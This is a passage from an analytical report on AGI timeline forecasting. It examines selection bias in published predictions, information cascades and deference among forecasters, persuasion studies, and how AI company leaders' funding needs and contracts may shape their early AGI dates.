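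In an updated version of the data, people's ages had almost no correlation (−0.017) with how long they expected to wait for AGI. If people predicted that AGI would arrive near the end of their lives, a 30-year-old might expect to wait 50 years and a 70-year-old only ten.

The law may still apply to predictions about mind uploading. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that uploading might directly save a person from death, whereas human-level AI would not. The failed test is therefore evidence against fear of death influencing AGI forecasts, but people can want AGI soon for other reasons. AI Impacts suggests checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it earlier.

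### How large the biases are

To estimate the biases, AI Impacts first cleaned the database. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes removing duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and adding some missing predictions. This left 65 predictions.

It also corrected cases in which the collectors had recorded only one side of a disagreement. Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass as human in conversation. The original database listed Kurzweil's prediction but omitted Kapor's opposing one. In another case, members of a group had apparently said whether AI would arrive within 70 years, much later or never. The database included only the "within 70 years" answers, so the group appeared to agree on a date that the questioner had chosen.

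For each prediction, AI Impacts noted the first year by which the statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. The medians for statements made since 2000 differed greatly:

| Group | Statements since 2000 | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | about 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

AGI researchers predicted dates for AGI that were 18 years earlier than those of other AI researchers, and AI Impacts treats this gap as an upper limit on the selection bias between the two groups. The bias could be much smaller, because some of the gap may come from what AGI researchers know. The estimate of a further gap of several decades between AI researchers and everyone else is close to guesswork, because it depends on six statements in the "others" group.

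AI Impacts concluded that public statements predict AI less than a decade earlier than surveys do. It matched seven surveys with statements by similar groups of people. In three of them, the survey median was 7, 11 and 23 years later than the median of the statements. In one it was two years earlier, and in the other three it fell within the range of the statements. The real gap could be somewhat larger, because someone who says that AI will exist by 2060 may expect it in 2040, but the database of statements would still record 2060.

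Surveys may lose sceptics too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to answer the questionnaire for Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), calling it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether non-respondents expected later dates. The three who answered showed no sign of this, but they are too few to settle the question.

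A bias of under a decade is too small to explain the current gap between company leaders and expert panels. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found in 2025 that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of AI lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The panel's date for AGI is about twenty years later than some of those leaders' dates. Publicity could explain part of the gap, but the leaders also belong to the most optimistic part of the field, see unreleased models and have money at stake.

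Selection also explains why public predictions are early better than it explains why they have moved closer. If optimists had always been more likely to speak, public predictions would have been too early in 2015 as well as in 2025. Selection could have moved the dates closer only if this bias grew. Journalists may well have begun to seek out people with short timelines after ChatGPT, for example. But dates also moved closer in AI Impacts' own survey, where this bias should be weak, and among the fixed group of forecasters whom FutureSearch followed. A change in who was speaking can therefore explain only part of the shift.

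### Why expertise could look the same

People who work on AGI might expect it sooner because they know more. They may see results before others do and better understand which obstacles are serious. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, considered this explanation and two others. One is selection, meaning that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it. The other is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take.

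If AGI researchers are better informed, outsiders should move their own forecasts towards the researchers' dates. But if the field attracts optimists, or its researchers underestimate the work ahead, outsiders should expect AGI later than those researchers predict.

Grace tried to distinguish the explanations by the shape of the predictions. The planning fallacy might shorten every wait by the same fraction, making the AGI researchers' curve a compressed copy of the other researchers' curve. Selection should make the AGI researchers' curve resemble the early part of the other curve. Expertise might narrow the range of dates, or rule out some dates that less informed people still consider possible. There were so few predictions that all three explanations fitted the data roughly equally well.

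The gap has not closed since. The AGI researchers' old median of 2033 is close to the Metaculus forecast of November 2030, and the other AI researchers' 2051 is almost the same as the 2050 that the expert panel gave in 2026. These groups used different definitions, so the match may be partly a coincidence. Progress has recently been faster than most experts expected, which makes expertise a more plausible explanation for the gap than it was in 2015. Selection could still explain it, since optimists would have done well in such a period whether or not they knew more.

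### What researchers said in 2025

A newer set of interviews contains evidence for both explanations. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so previously and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. The interviews covered AI that automates AI research and whether this could set off an intelligence explosion.

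Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work through steady improvements. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth and more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected gradual change. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

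The participants gave the same explanations for the divide that Grace had listed. A former company researcher attributed it to experience, saying that people inside the labs had watched progress for years and seen one objection after another turn out to be false. Participants at the companies also said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them, which is the sorting AI Impacts had described. Sceptics added that companies have to impress investors.

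The interviews also suggest that some academics with short timelines keep quiet. One PhD student said that anyone who raised such scenarios in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", but participants at the companies said managers encouraged these discussions. If academics hide their belief in fast progress, or company staff hide their doubts, the two groups' public views will differ more than their private ones.

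The recruitment limits what anyone can conclude from these answers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found participants in three ways:

- Seven came from a literature search for terms such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion".
- Eight came from workshops at two major AI conferences, on subjects such as self-improving models and AI for science.
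- Ten came from other participants' recommendations and from contacts made through ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a research programme that also funded the study.

Most of these people had probably thought about AI that improves AI before their interviews. Researchers who find the idea too silly to discuss would rarely appear in such a search, and might decline an interview if they did. Field and colleagues looked for dissenters and asked participants to recommend people who disagreed with them, which widened the range of opinions but did not make the sample representative. If the company researchers came mainly through personal contacts and the academics mainly through the literature search, the recruitment could have created some of the divide between the two groups.

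The analysis also has limits. The first author developed the categories alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The study did not collect AGI dates that could be compared with the older database.

The four former company researchers had seen the inside of a lab but no longer worked there. Their views on the path to automated research were mixed, which suggests that inside knowledge alone does not explain their former colleagues' confidence. But people who doubt a company's plans may be more likely to leave it, so selection may explain some of the difference.

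## Whether prominent optimists move other people's forecasts

Forecasters hear early dates for AGI more often than late ones because people with short timelines are more likely to publish them. Hearing these dates doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind. Economists have shown how a whole group can reach a wrong conclusion by following the first few people to give an opinion. But in the few experiments that come close to testing this for AI, people who already knew the subject hardly changed their views.

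### How a crowd can follow the wrong lead

In an information cascade, each person has good reason to copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described these cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. Their simplest model applies to any choice between two options, such as forecasting that AGI is near or that it is far off.

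Suppose AGI is far off. Each person gets one private clue, which is right 60% of the time. People then forecast in turn, seeing earlier forecasts but not the clues behind them.

1. Ann goes first and follows her own clue.
2. Bob can tell from Ann's choice what her clue was. If his own clue agrees, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin.
3. If Ann and Bob have both chosen "near", Carol chooses "near" too, whatever her own clue. Ann's clue certainly pointed to "near" and Bob's probably did, which outweighs Carol's one clue.
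4. Carol's choice therefore tells Dan nothing about her clue. He is in the same position as she was and makes the same choice, and so does everyone after him.

Ann and Bob are both right with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 48%, and both wrong with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 28%. In the remaining 24% of cases they disagree, their clues cancel out and Carol starts afresh. A cascade always forms in the end, and it is wrong with probability 28 / (28 + 48), or about 37%. In general, if each clue is right with probability p, the cascade is right with probability

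p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²).

A crowd of a million does no better. Someone who ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching other people hardly helps. If 101 people showed each other their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 2% of the time.

A slightly better-informed leader can make the crowd less accurate. Suppose everyone knows that Ann's clue is right 61% of the time, slightly more often than anyone else's. Bob and everyone else then follow her even when their own clues disagree, so the crowd is also right 61% of the time. It would be right 63% of the time if nobody had a better clue than the others. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), calls people like Ann "fashion leaders".

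### Where AI forecasting differs from the model

Forecasters can choose any date, not just "near" or "far". Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that when people can choose any point on a scale, even a weak clue usually shifts their choice a little. Others can then work out what the clue was, so no cascade forms. Forecasters also publish their reasons, which is closer to showing people the clue itself.

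New AI systems should also break up cascades, because a cascade rests on so little evidence that a small piece of public news can end it, and AI forecasters get news every few months. Forecasts changed direction in 2025 and 2026, which would be hard to explain if everyone were only copying earlier forecasts.

The model also leaves out a mistake that real people make. Its characters know exactly who saw what, but a real forecaster who hears "2030" from five people may not realise that four of them got it from the fifth. For example, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) open *AI 2027* by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A reader who counts the executives and the scenario as separate opinions may be counting some of the same optimism twice.

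*How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2017) proved that a crowd can avoid wrong cascades if its members occasionally answer without considering anyone else's view. These independent answers can become rarer over time, with the thousandth person needing to be only a tenth as likely to give one as the hundredth.

### Whose dates people adopt

In October 2022, Clarke asked users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two online forums where people often discuss AI timelines, whose views they deferred to most. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else (Clarke, *Deference on AI timelines*, 2023). The next group included Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher.

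Cotra's median at the time was about 2040, some 18 years away. The forecaster these people followed most therefore had a long timeline by this report's definition, and fewer of them followed Kokotajlo, whose timeline was much shorter. Deferring to Cotra would have moved a median of 2060 earlier but a median of 2030 later.

Anyone could answer the survey, so the respondents may not be typical even of the two forums. Clarke also suspected that people with independent views were more eager to respond, because having such views is prestigious, and that some of the people named less often were themselves deferring to the few named most. A commenter on his post added that some respondents might not want to admit, even to themselves, that they had no view of their own. If they are right, deference is more common than the answers suggest.

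### Famous forecasts and their readers

The futurist Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Shane Legg, who co-founded the leading AI company DeepMind, has given dates around 2028 for well over a decade. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that he formed his view around 2001, after Kurzweil's book convinced him that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially. So Kurzweil helped to persuade Legg, another prominent optimist, before Legg started the company.

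The two men had much less effect on the wider field. Their dates had been public for years when AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016 and 2022, and both times the researchers' combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was around 2060. That date moved substantially only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Perhaps people needed to see impressive AI before they would take the optimists seriously, but the optimists could not move the field by themselves.

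When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Five months later, AI Impacts found that researchers' forecast date had moved 13 years closer. The researchers had seen the same new systems as Hinton, so they could have changed their forecasts without his influence. There are only anecdotes about how many changed them because of him.

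Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) has at least been tested in an experiment. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or graduate training in machine learning, most of them academics. Each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random: an excerpt from Aschenbrenner's essay, one of two other warnings about technology, or an ordinary news article about AI safety that didn't mention AGI. Before and after reading, participants rated statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".

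None of the texts significantly changed participants' answers. One participant objected that a text's argument from orders of magnitude resembled Kurzweil's comparison of transistors on a chip with neurons in the brain. Only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past the reading stage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. He also did not ask for dates, and reading an excerpt for a few minutes is very different from discussing a long essay with colleagues for months. Still, the result counts against the idea that reading a vivid argument quickly changes experts' minds.

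Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in May 2025 when he discussed the AI race with China, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which draws on reporting by the Guardian. This suggests that the scenario had prominent readers, but it doesn't show that Vance changed his expectations or any policy because of it.

Forecasters' dates mostly moved later after *AI 2027*, the year's most famous forecast, came out in April 2025, both on Metaculus and in the fixed group that FutureSearch followed. If the scenario had strongly influenced them, their dates should have moved earlier. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted by Antena 3, attributed such changes to people realising how uneven AI's performance was. Dates might have moved even later without *AI 2027*, but disappointing news about AI progress evidently had a bigger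 effect than the scenario did.

The scenario had a much bigger effect on at least one reader outside the field. In *The Good News*, the blogger W. F. Twyman recalls feeling "existential dread" after reading it. He relaxed when the team moved its dates past 2030, and again when several of its members published a new scenario, *AI 2040*, which he took as a delay of thirteen years. His expectations followed the team's dates in both directions, although the date in the new title isn't simply a forecast, because that scenario describes a world where governments agree not to race to superintelligence.

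### Four months of argument

The largest test of persuasion was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. The long-run answers could not be checked until 2100, so the institute used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

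Hadshar (2023) reports the AI results in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* To avoid arguments over definitions, one question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. These were the median answers at the end of the tournament:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
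| Experts in all fields (12 to 15) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only (5) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

After four months of discussion, the experts still thought AGI by 2050 was more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did. The tournament also covered other threats to humanity, such as nuclear war. Across all these topics, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

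The superforecasters' answers to the Bostrom question moved closer together, with their standard deviation falling by 42%. Persuasion or deference within the group might explain this, but the narrower spread isn't enough to tell which. The AI experts' answers moved further apart, and their standard deviation roughly tripled, but there were only five experts, so one person could have caused the change.

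In the discussions, teams that argued for earlier dates cited Cotra's report and the forecasts of her colleague Holden Karnofsky, and pointed out that other people's forecasts had recently moved closer. But the superforecasters were not persuaded. On a separate question about "advanced AI", they gave a median of 2060, while Metaculus forecasters at the time gave 2040 for a similar but stricter set of tests.

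The wording of a question seems to have affected forecasts more than months of argument did. After the tournament, the institute asked superforecasters for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much as such AI would. Their median answer was 13%, lower than the 20.5% chance superforecasters had given in the tournament that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050. The definitions differ, and only some of the superforecasters answered both questions. But they gave the lower figure between November 2022 and February 2023, just as ChatGPT was making many other people expect AGI sooner.

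### Two groups who understood each other

The institute then held a smaller and more intensive debate, which Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) describe in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. They looked for "cruxes", meaning questions, usually answerable by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about the danger.

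The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, but much of that change had causes outside the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they moved so little. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics mostly wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated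 and gave little weight to theoretical arguments.

This suggests that experienced forecasters respond more to new results than to eloquence. But one of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030, so people who resist the other side's arguments may still follow their own side. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal important new information, rather than a desire to fit in, but they couldn't test this.

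### Newcomers are easier to persuade

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the views of 89 audience members before and after the hour-long event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

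| How much people already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The less people knew, the more the event changed their answers. No self-described expert moved towards Soares' view, although there were only ten of them and two accounted for the whole decline. The audience had chosen to come, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

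If dates work like risk estimates, a prominent optimist will have much more influence on journalists, politicians and new forecasters than on people who have worked on the question for years. An influx of newcomers could then make a community's median forecast earlier even if no established member changed their mind. But influence on newcomers doesn't explain the revisions in FutureSearch's group well, since most of its members had been publishing forecasts for years.

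None of these experiments measured anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. To test it, a researcher could show a well-known AGI forecast to a random half of the participants and then ask everyone for their own. Nobody seems to have published such a test. About 800 participants would usually be enough to detect a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, fewer than the 1,580 who responded to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey.

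### Why moving together doesn't prove influence

Suppose two forecasters both move their forecasts for AGI from 2040 to 2032 after a new model comes out. They may have done so independently, or one may have tested the model and the other copied her. Their published dates would be the same in either case.

The reactions to METR's report on Anthropic in November 2026 show how hard it is to separate influence from evidence. Mowshowitz describes how the AI Futures Project, Christiano, Patel and others revised their expectations at about the same time. He asked why people had needed METR's report before they believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. If they changed their minds only once a trusted group had published its report, that looks like influence. But AI companies have reasons to exaggerate and METR had seen internal data, so its report was also better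 evidence than the companies' own statements.

Some forecasters openly count other people's revisions as evidence. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that everyone who revised in early 2026 chose an earlier date, and its author concludes that he should probably do the same. This can be reasonable, since the others may know something he doesn't, but it becomes a problem when a third person counts his revision as independent evidence.

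Even without any copying, forecasts based on the same news are worth less than their number suggests. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. With fifteen forecasters, as in FutureSearch's chart, and a correlation of 0.5, that is only about two. A misleading benchmark that everyone trusts could create that correlation just as easily as a persuasive essay could. So even if optimists turned out to have no influence at all, agreement among forecasters would still be weaker evidence than it looks.

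### Data that could separate influence from news

The timing of panellists' answers could help separate the effect of new data from that of persuasion. The expert panel's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, and METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the model's 80% horizon was already within the range that the typical expert and superforecaster expected for the end of the year. Only panellists who answered after 8 May could have seen that result, so comparing their forecasts with those of earlier respondents would show the effect of a new measurement. A similar comparison around the publication of a famous essay with no new data would show the effect of persuasion. People who reply late may differ from those who reply early, but the institute could allow for this by using their answers from previous waves.

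The panel also shows why researchers need to follow individuals. Between the first and eighth waves, average expectations of AI's importance in 2040 rose only slightly, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level on the ten-level scale and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. If the institute also recorded what panellists had read, it could check whether readers of a particular scenario changed their forecasts differently from people who had seen the same new models but not the scenario.

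It would be much easier to tell whether prominent optimists move other people's forecasts if forecasters said how much they rely on others. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends naming those people instead of giving only a median. Publishing two forecasts would be better still, one based on the forecaster's own reasoning and one that takes other people's views into account. A forecaster in the online discussion *broad timelines* comes close to this. He usually gives something near his independent view "to avoid deference cascades", and explains that deferring to others would make his median somewhat later but also raise his probability of AGI arriving very soon.

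## What company leaders gain from early dates

The heads of the leading AI companies are among the most prominent optimists, and they constantly need investors, staff and data centres. Predicting an early date for AGI helps them get all three. If that motive drives their forecasts, the dates should change more with their companies' need for funding than with technical progress.

### What a nearer date is worth

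Investors value a future payment at less than its face value because they could earn a return elsewhere in the meantime and because the company may fail before it pays them. Suppose a company's only asset is a payment of $100 billion that it will receive on the day it builds AGI, and investors want a return of 20% a year. If the payment is t years away, it is worth $(100 / 1.2^t) billion today.

| Years until AGI | Value today of the $100 billion prize |
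|---|---|
| 3 | $57.9 billion |
| 5 | $40.2 billion |
| 8 | $23.3 billion |
| 15 | $6.5 billion |

At a discount rate of 20% a year, the company is worth about nine times as much if investors expect AGI in three years as it is if they expect it in 15 (1.2¹² ≈ 8.9). To raise $5 billion, it would have to sell about 9% of itself in the first case and 77% in the second. With a discount rate of 10%, the earlier date would make the company worth only three times as much, and with a rate of 30%, 23 times as much.

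A chief executive gets this benefit only if investors believe the date. The example also keeps the prize the same size, which may be wrong. If AGI is three years away, several companies might build it within months of each other, and competition would leave each with less.

### Investors, staff and data centres

In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, with AGI research as a stated purpose. Few investors would pay that price for a company whose main product might not arrive until the 2040s.

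The same arithmetic applies to hiring, because AI companies pay staff partly in shares. In the example above, a stake of 0.01% is worth $5.8 million to an engineer who expects AGI in three years, but about $650,000 to one who expects it in 15. An early date also appeals to people who care little about money but want to be there when AGI arrives.

The need to pay for data centres may be company leaders' strongest reason to want people to expect AGI soon, because the spending begins long before AGI would arrive. Anthropic has agreed to pay cloud companies around $450 billion over seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of those contracts, according to reporting that Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a company that expected AGI in 2045 could not use that expectation to justify buying chips now.

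Companies can also raise such sums without early dates. In late 2025 the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote in *AI in 2026* that Silicon Valley had been backing away from its talk of "AGI in 2027" since June. About five months later, Sequoia helped lead a $65 billion investment in Anthropic at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic's revenue growth gave Sequoia a good reason to invest even as the dates slipped. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $4 billion in July 2025 to over $9 billion in January 2026, and that the company expected more than $50 billion by the end of July.

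### What a missed date costs

An investor who pays $57.9 billion for the prize expects to have $100 billion three years later. If the company then says AGI is still three years away, the investment is still worth $57.9 billion, 42% less than promised. Staff who accepted shares instead of a higher salary lose in the same way. The company will also find it harder to convince people of its next forecast.

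Long contracts add to the damage if demand arrives later than planned. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes an agreement under which Anthropic will pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is ready. During a one-year delay, that contract alone would cost about $37 billion, more than twice Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026.

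Listed companies also face lawsuits from shareholders. A US statute protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Shareholders can rarely win a case just because a forecast turned out wrong. Courts also consider whether the speaker believed it and whether the company left out facts that undermined it.

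These drawbacks should discourage precise dates more than vague optimism, because a chief executive who says that AGI is "close" gets some of the benefit without setting a deadline that could be missed.

### What the executives have said

The statements below come from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) quotes the three statements from January 2025, and *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects several others. Musk's dates and those Hassabis gave in 2023 are less certain because they come from summaries in Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard*.

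| Said in | Speaker | What would exist | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Hassabis | AGI | 5 to 10 years (2028 to 2033) |
| August 2023 | Amodei | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | 2 to 3 years (2025 to 2026) |
| April 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 |
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days" |
| October 2024 | Amodei | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | As early as 2026, or much later |
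| November 2024 | Musk | AGI | 2026 |
| January 2025 | Altman | AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" | No date, but OpenAI knew how to build it |
| January 2025 | Amodei | AI better than people at almost everything | 2 to 3 years (2027 to 2028) |
| January 2025 | Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive capabilities | "A handful of years" |
| June 2025 | Hassabis | AGI | About 2030 |

Altman's "few thousand days" would end in March 2030 if he meant two thousand, or in December 2032 if he meant three thousand. In mid-2026, Fortune reported a forecast from him for 2030 and called it slightly less optimistic than other AI leaders' forecasts. It said Amodei expected AI to beat people at almost everything by 2027.

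In the discounting example, today's value depends only on how many years away AGI is. An executive who gave dates only to raise money would therefore keep AGI the same number of years away, moving the forecast year later as time passed. One who believed in a particular year would keep to it until new evidence came in.

Musk's dates look most like the first pattern. In April 2024 he said AI smarter than any human was between one and two years away, and in November he said the same of AGI. He also said in most years from 2015 that Tesla's cars would soon drive themselves. But two AI forecasts are little evidence, especially since they use different terms and come from a weak source.

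Hassabis looks more like someone with a settled belief. In 2023 his range for AGI was centred on about 2030, and two years later he still gave roughly that year, although in the autumn of 2024 he said it could take as long as ten years.

Amodei's record is harder to interpret because his target changed. In August 2023 he predicted it was two to three years away, and in January 2025 he gave the same range, which critics find suspicious. But his 2023 forecast was for something that could pass as an educated person in conversation, while in 2025 he meant AI that was better than people at almost everything, which is a much harder target. Frontier Voices' *Predictions* summarises a later position of 90% confidence in human-level AI within ten years, with a "hunch" that it could take only one or two.

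### Funding rounds and new results

Altman published his "few thousand days" essay on 23 September 2024, eleven days after OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. Nine days after the essay, OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. The essay may have been salesmanship, but o1 may also have made Altman more optimistic.

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, about two weeks after the company had presented o3, a model that did far better than earlier ones on several difficult tests. About two weeks later, he was at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres. The timing of his claim is consistent with both a response to technical progress and an effort to attract investment.

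Counting more forecasts that coincided with fundraising would not help much, because AI companies are almost always raising money. Anthropic announced new valuations in March and September 2025 and in February and May 2026, and went public in November 2026. A statement Amodei made on a random day between the start of 2025 and the IPO had about a three-in-four chance of falling within two months of one of those events. New models came out at least as often.

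A better test is to compare leaders with different financial needs. Hassabis runs part of Google and doesn't have to sell shares in DeepMind to outside investors. Yet between the autumn of 2024 and January 2025, he shortened his forecast from as much as ten years to three to five, as Altman and Amodei became more confident. This suggests that the new reasoning models influenced all three. The comparison is imperfect because Google also has to recruit researchers and explain its spending on data centres to shareholders.

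Another test is whether leaders say things that don't help them raise money. In August 2025, days after launching GPT-5, Altman told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term". OpenAI was then discussing a share sale that would value it at about $500 billion, so if he had only wanted to attract investors, he would have had reason to give a confident date. A less generous reading is that GPT-5 had disappointed many users and Altman was dropping a promise he might not keep.

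Altman gave rather different messages on consecutive days in late 2026. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. *ChatGPT Turns 4* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports their statement that pausing training in September had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. The next day, Altman spoke at a conference run by Amazon's cloud business, which was announcing a larger partnership with OpenAI. *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (Business Standard, 2026) reports him saying that OpenAI's next models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. The report gives no date for AGI, although Altman expected progress to speed up again in 2027.

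Someone might say both things because they believe superintelligence is near, or because they have noticed that powerful products appeal to customers and that the public approves of restraint.

### When AGI was a term in a contract

For years, the arrival of AGI would have had direct financial consequences for OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to the company. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had built such a system. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

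Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the terms changed:

| Version | Test for AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's decision | Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors | Microsoft's rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's declaration, confirmed by an independent expert panel | Payments to Microsoft and its access to research methods |
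| April 2026 | None | Nothing |

The reported profit threshold is a poor measure of ability. OpenAI might make $100 billion in profit from advertising with a chatbot that could not do most jobs. It might also build a system that could do nearly all of them and make little profit because competitors had one too.

The October 2025 agreement had a more workable test, but large sums still depended on the result. According to OpenAI's announcement (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. But it would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 even if AGI arrived earlier, which removed much of the loss it had feared.

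If OpenAI had earned $50 billion a year in revenue and owed Microsoft a fifth of it, verification by the panel one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. OpenAI would have gained from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, even if their engineers agreed about what the technology could do.

When OpenAI announced new funding in February 2026, it and Microsoft issued a joint statement that the terms of their partnership had not changed. Microsoft said they wanted people to understand the new investments in the context of that partnership. Two months later, the companies removed the terms' dependence on AGI. OpenAI now makes capped payments to Microsoft until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same.

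The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare that AGI had arrived, which is different from a reason to predict it. An early forecast might have helped prepare for a declaration, but it could also have made Microsoft a tougher negotiator. If the clause had been a major cause of Altman's optimism, he should have become more cautious after April 2026, but his remarks in December suggest he did not.

### Anthropic's advice to government and its prospectus

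In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House, which had asked for advice on AI policy, that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use the same digital tools as a person, work independently for days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and other machines.

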